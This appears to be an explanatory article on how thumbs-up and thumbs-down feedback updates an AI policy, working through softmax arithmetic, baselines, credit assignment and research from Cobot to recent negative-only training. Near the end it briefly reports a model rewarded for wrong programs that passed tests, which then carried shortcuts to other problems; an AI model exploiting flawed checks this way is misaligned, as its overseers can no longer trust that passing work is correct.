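# How thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback trains a policy, and what full RLHF adds

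## The training loop and its parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a score that a program can compute, such as the points in a video game, and adjusts the system to raise that score. For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, nobody knows how to define such a score. Most people can recognise a helpful reply when they see one, so RLHF uses their judgements instead.

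The simplest version is the direct loop. The system acts, a person gives that action a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a program immediately makes the action more or less likely in future. Companies that train large language models mostly use a longer procedure, the RLHF pipeline, in which a second neural network learns to predict people's judgements and its predictions are then used to train the system. Both use the same few quantities, and the direct loop is small enough to work through by hand.

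### One turn of the loop

Suppose an assistant receives the message "Book a table for Friday", which leaves out the restaurant, the hour and the number of guests. The assistant can (A) guess the missing details and answer at once, (B) ask a clarifying question or (C) decline. At the start of training, it does A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1.

The situation, which textbooks call the "state", is the message plus the conversation before it. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into those three probabilities. The program then uses them to draw the assistant's action at random. Suppose it draws B, which has a one-in-five chance. The assistant asks which restaurant the user has in mind and how many people are coming, the user presses thumbs-up, and the program records +1. It would have recorded −1 for a thumbs-down.

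Next, the program calculates a small adjustment to the policy that would make B more probable in this situation, multiplies it by the mark, and applies the result. A mark of −1 reverses the adjustment, making B less probable. After the thumbs-up, B's probability is a little above 0.2, and the combined probability of A and C has fallen by the same amount, since the three must sum to 1. The loop then repeats with the updated policy on the next ambiguous request.

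Without the random draw, the assistant would always take its most probable action, which is to answer at once, and no user would ever get the chance to approve of a question. Even with the draw, C comes up only about once in ten requests, so the program learns slowly what people think of C. A thumbs-down on A lowers A's probability and so raises those of B and C, although the user has rated only A. Even if users would dislike a refusal more than a bad guess, refusals therefore become more common for a while, until some user sees one and marks it down.

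### Policy, weights, reward, return and advantage

Inside the policy are adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes nothing else. From the weights and the situation the policy computes a score for each action, the action preference. The textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* describes two ways of doing this. A deep neural network can compute the preference, and then the weights are all the connection strengths in the network. Or the preference can be a plain weighted sum:

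h(s, a) = w₁x₁(s, a) + w₂x₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, each x is a measurable feature of the two (for instance, whether the message names a time), and each w is a weight. In the simplest case, each action has its own single weight, which is its preference.

Preferences can be any numbers at all, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. With three actions the policy is

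π(a | s) = exp h(s, a) / [exp h(s, A) + exp h(s, B) + exp h(s, C)]

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Preferences of 1.95 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C give the assistant's starting point: their exponentials are roughly 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, and dividing by 10 yields 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three preferences would leave the probabilities exactly where they were, because only the gaps count. An exponential is also never zero, so no action disappears completely, however many thumbs-down it collects.

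The reward is the number that arrives after an action. In a video game it might be the points just scored. In the direct loop it is the mark itself:

r = +1 for thumbs-up, −1 for thumbs-down

If the user presses nothing, r is 0 and the weights stay as they are.

Most reinforcement learning looks further than one reward, because an action can pay off late. The return adds up the present reward and the later ones, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how long it takes to arrive:

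G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an impatient user gives the clarifying question a thumbs-down, then gives both the booking and the confirmation message a thumbs-up. With γ = 0.9, the return from the question onward is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71, so this feedback would make the policy more likely to ask. With γ = 0, the return is −1, so the same feedback would make it less likely to ask.

The right value of γ for human marks is debatable. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's later consequences before judging it, so the mark directly labels recent behaviour and the learner need not add up future marks. On that view, the direct loop is right to use γ = 0. But the view depends heavily on the trainer being attentive. A trainer who understands the task may approve of a question because it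 will lead to a better booking, but the impatient user above was reacting to the delay.

The last quantity, advantage, measures an action against the policy's own average. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey, define it as

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the return to expect from following the policy all along. When only the immediate mark counts, Q is just the average mark for that action. Say users' marks average 0 for A, +0.8 for B and −0.6 for C. Then V is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.10, and the advantages are −0.10, +0.70 and −0.70. Answering at once pleases people exactly as often as it annoys them, yet its advantage is slightly negative, because the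 policy as a whole does slightly better than that.

### Marks, demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is one of several ways for a person to steer a learning system, and it carries little information. It gives one of two values for one action, without a reason or an alternative. Its great advantage is that it takes little effort to give. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, pointed out that a trainer need only watch, judge and send a signal, by pressing a button or saying "good" or "bad", and that people can often tell that something went badly without knowing why. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

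In a demonstration, a person does the task instead of judging it. A demonstrator shown the message about Friday would write the clarifying question, and the learner would get the right action without first having to draw it at random. For an assistant that composes free text, a whole written reply conveys far more than a thumb does. But a demonstration doesn't show how bad the other actions are, and people can't always do the task they want done. Knox and Stone's examples are piloting a simulated helicopter and controlling a robot with more moving parts than a simple interface can handle. Zhang and colleagues describe a further weakness of copying, which is that the learner sees only the situations a competent person gets into. Once it makes a mistake, it is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and its errors compound.

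Corrections deal with that weakness. The learner acts first, and the person then supplies the action it should have taken, so the instruction covers situations the learner actually reaches. DAgger, a method from 2011, works similarly. It gathers demonstrations for the situations that the learner's own behaviour produces, adds them to the old ones and retrains. If the assistant guesses at a restaurant and the user writes "you should have asked me which one", that reply both marks A down and marks B up. A correction takes longer than pressing a thumb button, and the user has to know what the better action was.

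In a comparison, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The choice ranks the outputs but doesn't show whether either was good. A user who prefers the clarifying question to the guess may still think both were poor. Two thumbs-up marks show that both actions were acceptable, but not which was better. Users can give marks during normal use of a product, but someone usually has to set up comparisons because a person in the middle of a conversation doesn't normally see a second output.

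### From Cobot to the RLHF pipeline

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001, *Cobot*) described an early system close to the direct loop, a software agent named Cobot in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as staying silent, proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a sentiment. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking it, which users did to each other anyway, also counted, but for less. The program credited each reward or punishment to Cobot's most recent action, with some credit going to earlier ones, and adjusted a table of weights by a policy-gradient method, the family of updates that the direct loop uses. It kept a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of the users present.

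Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest. 218 of them gave twenty marks or fewer, and for the majority the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. "User M" gave 594 marks, and the policy for that user ended up choosing roll calls with probability 0.99. "User S" gave 69, which raised the probability of social commentary from 0.11 to 0.38. These are two people in one community, and Isbell and colleagues said that nobody could repeat the experiment. The learned preferences did affect Cobot's behaviour as well as its weights, because when User M entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what User M had rewarded.

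Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed this partly to boredom, since LambdaMOO users prized novelty, and partly to satisfied users no longer bothering to reward Cobot once it had learned their preferences. User M and User S both gave less feedback as Cobot came to suit them better. Average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, could therefore fall even when learning succeeded, which makes it a poor measure when the rewards come from people who can stop giving them.

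In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had volunteers train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen by giving it reward and punishment. The learning algorithm treated every signal as feedback on something the robot had already done, but the volunteers often also used reward to point the robot towards what it should do next. This is a problem for a direct loop, because a thumbs-up meant to encourage the next step strengthens the previous one. *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, a related account of the same platform by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, adds that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Thomaz and Breazeal altered the robot so that it could take guidance as well as feedback, and in a second user study it learned significantly better on several measures.

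The next systems used the trainer's marks differently. Knox and Stone's TAMER (2008–09) learned to predict the marks and took the action with the best prediction. COACH (2017) treated a mark as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it was than the learner's current behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced marks on single actions with comparisons between short video clips to reduce the human time required. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks could take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person supplying every reward would have to sit through all of it. The researchers trained a network on the comparisons and used its output as the reward, so they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

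OpenAI used that design in 2022 to turn a language model into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and at the end of that year into ChatGPT. The procedure had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers written by people, training a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and reinforcement learning against the reward model. Most people first encountered the idea through ChatGPT, so the name of the general approach came to mean this particular procedure. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls RLHF "an important technical and storytelling tool", and its value for storytelling probably explains much of the name's success.

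The use of the term "RLHF" has kept changing. Lambert now organises the same book around "the canonical RLHF recipe" and presents RLHF as the core around which a wider set of post-training techniques grew. Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after its first, long training on text. The label therefore fits the early systems badly. Cobot learned by reinforcement from human feedback, yet few people today would call it RLHF, because it had no reward model. Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that TAMER's algorithm should not count as reinforcement learning at all, yet histories of RLHF, including Lambert's, regularly start with it.

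## From one thumb to new action probabilities

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down changes the policy by adjusting its action preferences. The update rule comes from calculating how much the log-probability of the judged action changes when one preference changes slightly.

### The update rule

Leave the situation out of the notation for now, so that h(b) is the preference for action b and π(b) is its probability. For the action a that the program has drawn, the logarithm of the softmax formula is

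log π(a) = h(a) − log[exp h(A) + exp h(B) + exp h(C)]

Now raise one preference h(b) by a tiny amount. The first term changes only if b is the drawn action. The second term grows at the rate exp h(b) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is π(b). So log π(a) changes at the rate 1 − π(b) if b is the drawn action and −π(b) if it is any other. The direct loop multiplies this rate by the mark f and by a small positive number α, the step size:

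Δh(b) = α × f × (1[b = a] − π(b))

Here 1[b = a] equals 1 for the judged action and 0 for the others. A thumbs-up raises the preference for the judged action and lowers the preferences for the others, and a thumbs-down does the reverse. In both cases, the changes sum to zero.

Williams (1992) gave the general form in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. His REINFORCE rules change each weight by α(r − c)e, where r is the reward, c is a reference value called the baseline, and e is the rate at which the log-probability of the action changes with that weight. Textbooks call the case with one preference per action the gradient bandit algorithm, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

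The logarithm corrects for how often the program draws each action. The slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), and the program draws action a with frequency π(a), so over many draws the division cancels the frequency and leaves the slope of the average mark. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward, provided the way rewards arise stays fixed over time. Cobot's users broke that condition when they stopped rewarding it once they were satisfied or bored.

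COACH, an algorithm that treats a mark as an estimate of advantage, uses this rule with a person's feedback in place of the reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues used it to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a new decision every 33 milliseconds from noisy image features.

### Six marks on the same request

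In this example, the assistant answers at once (A) with probability 0.7, asks a clarifying question (B) with probability 0.2 and declines (C) with probability 0.1. The step size is 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the changes in probability easy to see. With a step size of 0.1, a thumbs-up on B would raise its probability only from 0.20 to 0.22.

With step size 1, a thumbs-up on B changes the three preferences by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1. They go from 1.95, 0.69 and 0 to about 1.25, 1.49 and −0.10. The exponentials are now 3.48, 4.45 and 0.90, which sum to 8.83, and dividing by that sum gives 0.39, 0.50 and 0.10. The same arithmetic gives the other five cases:

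| Judged action and mark | A: answer | B: ask | C: decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any mark | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A, thumbs-up | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| A, thumbs-down | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| B, thumbs-up | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B, thumbs-down | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| C, thumbs-up | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| C, thumbs-down | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

(Some rows miss 1 by a hundredth because of rounding.)

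The thumbs-down on C also lowers B's probability from 0.20 to 0.14, although nobody judged B. B's preference rose by 0.2, but A's rose by 0.7, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between preferences. A thumbs-down raises the other actions' preferences in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains the most. For small steps, an unjudged action gains probability from a thumbs-down exactly when its probability plus that of the rejected action exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.54 here. A and C add up to 0.8, so A gains when C is rejected, but B and C add up to only 0.3, so B loses.

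Approval and disapproval have different effects, even though the formula differs only in a sign. A thumbs-up makes the rated action more likely, while a thumbs-down makes it less likely and leaves the policy's existing probabilities to determine what replaces it. A user who presses thumbs-down on a refusal may have wanted a clarifying question, but the update mostly encourages guessing, because the assistant was already more likely to guess than to ask. With three actions, a few more ratings will correct this. But a language model picks each word or piece of a word from tens of thousands of candidates, so its existing probabilities almost entirely determine what replaces a rejected choice.

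### The average of many marks

A single update depends on which action the program happened to draw. To see where training is heading, average over the draws. Let m(b) be the average mark that users give action b. With probability π(b) the program draws b, and b's preference then changes on average by α m(b)(1 − π(b)). With probability π(a) it draws some other action a, and b's preference changes on average by −α m(a)π(b). Adding these up, each weighted by its probability, gives

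average Δh(b) = α × π(b) × (m(b) − m̄)

where m̄ is the policy's average mark, so the last factor is the advantage. With the advantages worked out earlier, −0.10 for A, +0.70 for B and −0.70 for C, the expected changes at step size 1 are −0.07, +0.14 and −0.07. A and C lose equally. Users dislike refusals far more than guesses, but the assistant guesses seven times as often.

The baseline in Williams's formula follows from the same sum. Subtracting a constant c from every mark lowers all the averages, including m̄, by c, so the differences between them don't change. A baseline therefore changes the size of individual updates but not the average update. Suppose users approve of nine answers in ten whatever the assistant does, so that the average mark is 0.8. Without a baseline, nearly every draw pushes the probability of the drawn action up by the full amount, and these pushes cancel only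 over many draws. With a baseline of 0.8, an approval counts as +0.2 and a disapproval as −1.8, so the policy moves little after each of the frequent approvals and much more after a rare disapproval. Lambert gives a moving average of recent rewards as one of the simplest baselines.

Recoding the marks works in much the same way. If a designer writes a thumbs-down as 0 instead of −1, the difference between any two average marks halves. The average update keeps its direction but shrinks by half, and doubling the step size restores it. Under 0/1 coding, only a thumbs-up changes the policy. Williams showed that, for simple units, his rule then coincides with an older scheme called "reward-inaction". Recoding also changes the noise. If the approval rate is similar for every action and the step size has been doubled, 0/1 coding is noisier than ±1 coding whenever users approve more than a quarter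 of the time.

All this assumes that users mark all actions equally often. They rarely do, and the coding then affects what the assistant learns, because coding a thumbs-down as 0 makes it indistinguishable from silence. Suppose 5% of users approve of a guess and the rest say nothing, while 30% approve of a clarifying question and 30% disapprove. With marks of −1 and +1, the guess averages 0.05 and the question 0, so training favours guessing. With marks of 0 and 1, the guess still averages 0.05 but the question averages 0.30, so training favours asking. Similarly, if the program subtracts a positive baseline only when a mark arrives, it lowers the average reward most for the actions users mark most often.

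### A judge who approves of everything

If a user presses thumbs-up every time, every action has an average mark of 1, so every advantage is 0 and the average update is 0. With a baseline of 1, each single update is also 0, and the policy doesn't change. This is the right outcome, because identical marks give no information about which action is better.

Without a baseline, the policy changes even if the user approves every action. Whatever action the program draws first becomes more probable, so it is more likely to be drawn and approved again. In the table, B's probability after the first step is 0.14 if the program drew A and 0.50 if it drew B. Over a long run, the policy increasingly often assigns a probability close to 1 to a single action, which is determined by chance.

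Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Beyond variance reduction* and called it committal behaviour. In one test, a program chose between two actions worth 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline gives marks of 2 and 1, like those from a judge who likes both actions but prefers one. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the share that got stuck on the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

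Their experiment used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the drawn action, so updates do not shrink as the policy becomes certain. Under the ordinary rule they do shrink, and after n approvals in a row at step size 1, the other action's probability has fallen only to about 1/(2n). That decline is slow enough that the program will eventually draw the other action again. The ordinary rule can therefore spend a long time on the wrong action without getting stuck there permanently, and Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result for it in the two-action case.

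They also found that baselines do more than reduce noise. On a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates, one a full point higher than the other. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best. A high baseline turns many approvals into mild disapprovals, which keeps the policy trying alternatives for longer. The usual textbook account, that a baseline only steadies the updates, is therefore correct about the average effect of a single update, but the choice of baseline can still change the policy that a full training run produces.

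### Correcting a near-certain habit

Because of the factor 1 − π(b), feedback on an action has less effect the more probable that action already is. Suppose an assistant with only two options guesses with probability 0.99 and asks with probability 0.01. With the step size still at 1, a thumbs-down on a guess lowers the preference for guessing by 0.01 and raises the preference for asking by 0.01. The probability of guessing drops from 0.9900 to 0.9898. If users only give thumbs-downs to guesses, it takes a little over fifty to make the two options equally likely, or about five hundred if guessing starts at 0.999. A single thumbs-up on a question would do far more, raising the probability of asking from 0.01 to about 0.07, but the assistant asks only once in a hundred requests.

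Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, raised this as an objection to COACH. They predicted that scaling feedback by the policy's gradient would dampen it when a probability is close to 0 or 1, and so make the policy harder for a teacher to rectify. Their own robot used a simpler rule, which adds the mark straight to the preference of the judged action and leaves the others alone:

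Δh(a) = β × f

With β = 1, five thumbs-downs lower the assistant's probability of taking the action from 0.99 to below 0.5, and seven are enough if it starts at 0.999. Najar and colleagues left the comparison with COACH for later work, so they present their objection as a prediction, but this arithmetic supports it.

The importance of the objection depends on how the policy became certain. If approvals alone raised the probability of guessing from 0.5 to 0.99, that took about fifty of them under the gradient rule, and about fifty disapprovals undo it, which seems fair. The objection is more serious when the certainty came from another source, such as a reward computed by a program, which is the case Najar and colleagues had in mind, or a language model's first training on text. A user then needs dozens of disapprovals to remove a habit that no one ever approved.

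The direct rule has a serious drawback of its own. It can strengthen a common action more than one users like better, because its average change, β π(b) m(b), doesn't subtract the policy's average mark. If users give guesses an average of +0.5 and questions +0.8, an assistant that guesses 70% of the time and asks 20% of the time adds an average of 0.35β to the preference for guessing and only 0.16β to the preference for asking. Subtracting the policy's average mark first would fix the direction but remove the direct rule's speed advantage, because the average change would then be the same as under the gradient rule and just as slow near certainty. The direct rule's steps also never shrink, so a run of early approvals can lock the policy onto one action permanently, much as happened in the experiments with natural policy gradient.

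Slow escape also affects policies trained without human feedback. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes how the average and variance of the ordinary update nearly vanish when a policy puts high probability on poor actions, so that even random noise barely moves it. The paper proposes a different gradient estimate that uses noise in the rewards to escape.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, traced part of the problem to bad alternatives. In the assistant's case, occasional refusals that users hate pull the policy's average mark below the average for guessing. Guessing then has a positive advantage, and nearly all of it counts in the average update because the probability of guessing is close to 1. A good but rare action has a larger advantage, but its low probability makes it count for almost nothing. In one of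 their examples, three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. In the average update at the start, the preference for the second-best action grows more than four times as fast as that for the best, because the program draws it five times as often. Ordinary policy gradient moved toward near-certainty on an inferior action and needed over 7,000 iterations to escape, even with no noise in the updates. Mei and Osband's remedy, which gives little weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average, escaped much faster.

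### One mark in many situations

So far, each action has had its own preference in a single situation. A policy that handles more than a few situations has to compute preferences from shared weights, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in one situation also changes behaviour in others.

The weighted sum from the previous section is enough to show how. Describe a message by two features: x₁ is 1 if it asks for a booking, and x₂ is 1 if it leaves out necessary details. Each action has one weight per feature, and its preference is the sum of the weights for the features present. REINFORCE changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so a mark on action a in situation s changes the preferences in another situation s′ by

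Δh(s′, b) = α × f × (1[b = a] − π(b | s)) × [x₁(s)x₁(s′) + x₂(s)x₂(s′)]

The bracket counts the features the two messages share. "Book a table for Friday" has both features, so its overlap with itself is 2, and a step size of 0.5 reproduces the changes worked out above. "Get me a taxi from home to the station at six tonight" is a booking with nothing missing, so its overlap with the first message is 1 and it receives half the change. Suppose the assistant initially responds to the taxi message by acting at once with probability 0.90, asking with probability 0.05 and declining with probability 0.05. After a single thumbs-up for the clarifying question about the table, those probabilities become 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06. The probability of asking has doubled, even though the taxi message needs no clarification. The probabilities for a request to translate a sentence, which has neither feature, don't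 change.

Training can correct this if users also mark responses to taxi requests. When they mark down needless questions, the weight on "asks for a booking" falls. Over many marks, the weight on "leaves out details" comes to account for the difference between requests that need a question and those that don't. Until then, each group of users partly reverses the effect of the other's feedback.

In a deep network, nobody chooses the features. The same formula holds to a first approximation, but the overlap is between two lists of slopes, each with one entry for every weight, perhaps billions in all. The overlap can be positive, zero or negative, and a developer can't tell in advance which situations a mark will affect. The method is usable because marks affect other situations, since no group of users could mark every message that people might send. But sharing weights weakens guarantees proved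 for separate preferences. Mei and Osband built an exact counterexample in which their faster method stops at a suboptimal policy when two situations share weights and have conflicting advantages. When they tried the method on an image-recognition task with a shared network, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient, so such failures may be rare in practice.

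### Approval alone and disapproval alone

Researchers can directly test how approvals and disapprovals differ by training one copy of a language model on approvals only and another on disapprovals only. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using 7,500 competition problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker gave +1 to correct solutions and −1 to incorrect ones. The researchers had to switch off the usual rescaling of marks around their average, because when every mark in a batch is the same, rescaling leaves the model nothing to learn from, as with the judge who approves of everything.

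One measure was the share of test problems the model solved in one attempt, which shows how often a user given one answer would get a correct one. The other was the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts, which shows how many problems the model can still solve. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder exam.

| Marks used in training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
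|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Approvals only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Disapprovals only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, approvals at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, telling the model only what was wrong worked slightly better on the first attempt than telling it only what was right. Training on approvals alone also made the model lose solutions it could previously find, since each approval makes one solution more likely and all others less likely, including correct ones the model didn't happen to write. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weaker evidence, because the exam has only thirty problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two of them.

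This is consistent with the point that a thumbs-down gives no direction, because a rejected word's probability goes to the other candidates in proportion to what they already had. This model already solved 63% of the problems at the first attempt, and its second choices were often good. The damping near certainty, a drawback elsewhere, also helps here. A wrong solution consists mostly of sensible words, and the checker's −1 applies equally to all of them, but the probabilities of words the model was almost sure of, such as ordinary grammar, hardly change. Zhu and colleagues' objective uses the probability of each word instead of its logarithm, which scales the changes differently but leaves the shares between the alternatives the same.

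However, after hundreds of updates, training on disapprovals alone made the model noticeably worse, while adding approvals at one-tenth weight avoided this. The experiments also mostly used Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics. A model that usually behaves badly would have worse second choices to fall back on.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result for first attempts. The paper describes training Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on programming problems, with each program checked against a few public tests. The method pushes down programs that fail and never pushes up programs that pass. It uses the passes only to set the strength of the push. If none of the 16 programs written for a problem passes, the method skips the problem, because the model has shown no better alternative for the probability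 to move to. On the CodeContests benchmark, the untrained model solved 25.0% of problems in one attempt, the negative-only version 26.9%, and a version that also pushed up passing programs 37.2%. With 512 attempts, the negative-only version solved the most, at 67.0%, compared with 51.1% for the untrained model and 48.5% for the two-sided version. Two-sided training was clearly better for an assistant that gives each user one answer, but the negative-only version would be the better choice for someone who can run hundreds of programs and keep one that works.

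The checkers in these experiments are more reliable when they reject a program than when they approve one. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but about a fifth of the programs that passed the public tests on CodeContests were wrong too. Xu and colleagues chose to learn only from rejections for this reason. A user's thumbs-down doesn't guarantee that an answer is wrong, since it may express impatience with a correct one. Neither experiment shows whether a policy would learn as well from people's disapprovals.

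Xu and colleagues' results also show how far the effects of marks can spread through shared weights. Training on CodeContests with both kinds of mark lowered the model's score on two programming benchmarks it had not trained on, from 13.6% to 12.7% and from 34.4% to 32.6% with 16 attempts, and raised its score on a third from 22.9% to 24.6%. Training with only negative marks raised all three scores, to 15.8%, 40.6% and 32.1%. One likely reason is that two-sided training rewarded wrong programs that passed the tests, and the model then used any shortcuts in those programs on other problems.

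## Which action a thumb is credited to

A chat product can put thumb buttons under each reply, which ties each mark to a specific action. When a person trains a robot or a game character, it keeps moving and has often started another action by the time the person presses a button. The training program therefore needs a rule for which earlier actions to credit with each mark, a problem researchers call credit assignment. It also needs a rule for whether an action should get credit for marks that arrive after further actions.

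### Allowing for reaction time

People usually press a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The delay matters only if the agent acts quickly. Knox and Stone found that trainers can judge single actions when several seconds separate them, but not when the agent acts several times a second. Their Tetris player placed less than one piece a second, so they could credit each button press to the latest placement. Their simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, so a trainer who took 0.45 seconds to react was about three actions late.

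For fast tasks, TAMER divides each mark among recent actions. The designer chooses a probability density for the trainer's delay, which is a curve whose area between two times gives the probability that the delay falls between them. If an action began t₁ seconds before the mark and ended t₀ seconds before it, its share of the mark is

c = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = t₀ to x = t₁

where p is the density. The shares of all the actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone's example is a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, a curve that rises quickly to a peak and then falls away slowly. They give zero probability to any delay under 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that nobody reacts that fast.

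Suppose a robot changes action every half second, a trainer presses thumbs-up just as one action ends, and the gamma curve starts at 0.2 seconds. The +1 then divides as follows:

| When the action took place | Share of the mark |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 seconds before the press | 0.29 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 seconds before | 0.49 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 seconds before | 0.17 |
| Earlier | 0.05 |

TAMER uses these shares when it learns to predict marks, and a direct loop could use them by multiplying each action's update by its share. The second-to-last action gets the most credit, but about half of the mark goes to the actions around it, even if the trainer was thinking only of that action. These errors tend to cancel over many marks if the surrounding actions vary. But if the robot always hesitates before a good turn, every approval of the turn also strengthens the hesitation.

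Knox and Stone assumed that each mark is aimed at exactly one action. They expected this to be wrong sometimes but thought the harm would be small, because the credit is spread over recent events. The curve can also be crude. For the car, they used a flat curve, with every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely. If the mark arrives at the end of an action, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

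### Fixed delays and eligibility traces

The real-time version of COACH uses a single fixed delay and a running record called an eligibility trace. MacGlashan and colleagues matched each mark to the action their robot had chosen six 33-millisecond steps earlier, a delay of 198 milliseconds. That is the fastest reaction in the human range, so on its own it would usually pick an action that came too late. The trace extends the credit further back. At every step the program computes

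e ← λe + g

Δw = α × f × e

where g is the adjustment that would make the action of six steps ago more probable, e is the trace, and λ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. As before, f is the mark, α is the step size and w stands for the weights. The action six steps back counts in full, the one before it counts λ times as much, the one before that λ² times, and so on. The trace keeps running when there is no mark.

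For ordinary marks of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's credit halves about every 0.45 seconds. An action 0.8 seconds before the press counts for 40%. Unlike TAMER's shares, which sum to 1, these weights can sum to 20, so a thumbs-up after a robot has been rolling forward for several seconds strengthens "forward" far more than a thumbs-up after a single step.

The trainer could also press a button worth +4, which used a separate trace with λ = 0.9999. Credit in that trace takes nearly four minutes to halve. MacGlashan and colleagues trained each behaviour in under two minutes, so a +4 credited everything the robot had done since training began, with the earliest actions still at about 70% of full weight. The trainer once taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. This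 works only when nearly everything on the way deserved approval, because a wrong turn at the start would have earned almost as much credit as the final approach. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew when to use the long trace, but someone with a single thumbs-up button can't choose how far back the credit goes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapts COACH to a deep neural network that controls a character in Minecraft from screen pixels. The character acted more slowly, and a delay of one step, just over a second, worked well. The paper replaces the single running trace with stored windows of experience. Each window ends with a mark and contains no other mark, so a later disapproval can't weaken actions that an earlier approval covered. The program repeatedly draws a random batch of windows, computes a trace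 within each one, and makes one update from their average, so it can learn from the same mark many times. People trained the character in 10 to 15 minutes.

Reused marks were given for actions chosen by an earlier version of the policy. To account for this, Arumugam and colleagues multiply each entry in a trace by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the character took it. An action whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 counts two and a half times as much.

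### When nobody presses anything

COACH and the 2009 version of TAMER both ignore silence. Knox and Stone's reason was that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the agent was already good enough. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a later version that records silence as a mark of 0 and learns from it. A 0 has no effect in the direct loop, but it does here because the system learns to predict marks. If it predicts +0.8 for an action and the trainer stays silent, its prediction for that action falls.

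Silence can also reveal the trainer's opinion. Zhang and colleagues summarise studies by Robert Loftin and colleagues, who found that some trainers praise correct actions and ignore wrong ones, others punish wrong actions and ignore correct ones, and a few hardly respond at all. Loftin's group built an algorithm called SABL that treats each response as evidence about which action the trainer wants. It accounts for these habits with adjustable estimates of how often the trainer gives explicit praise or punishment.

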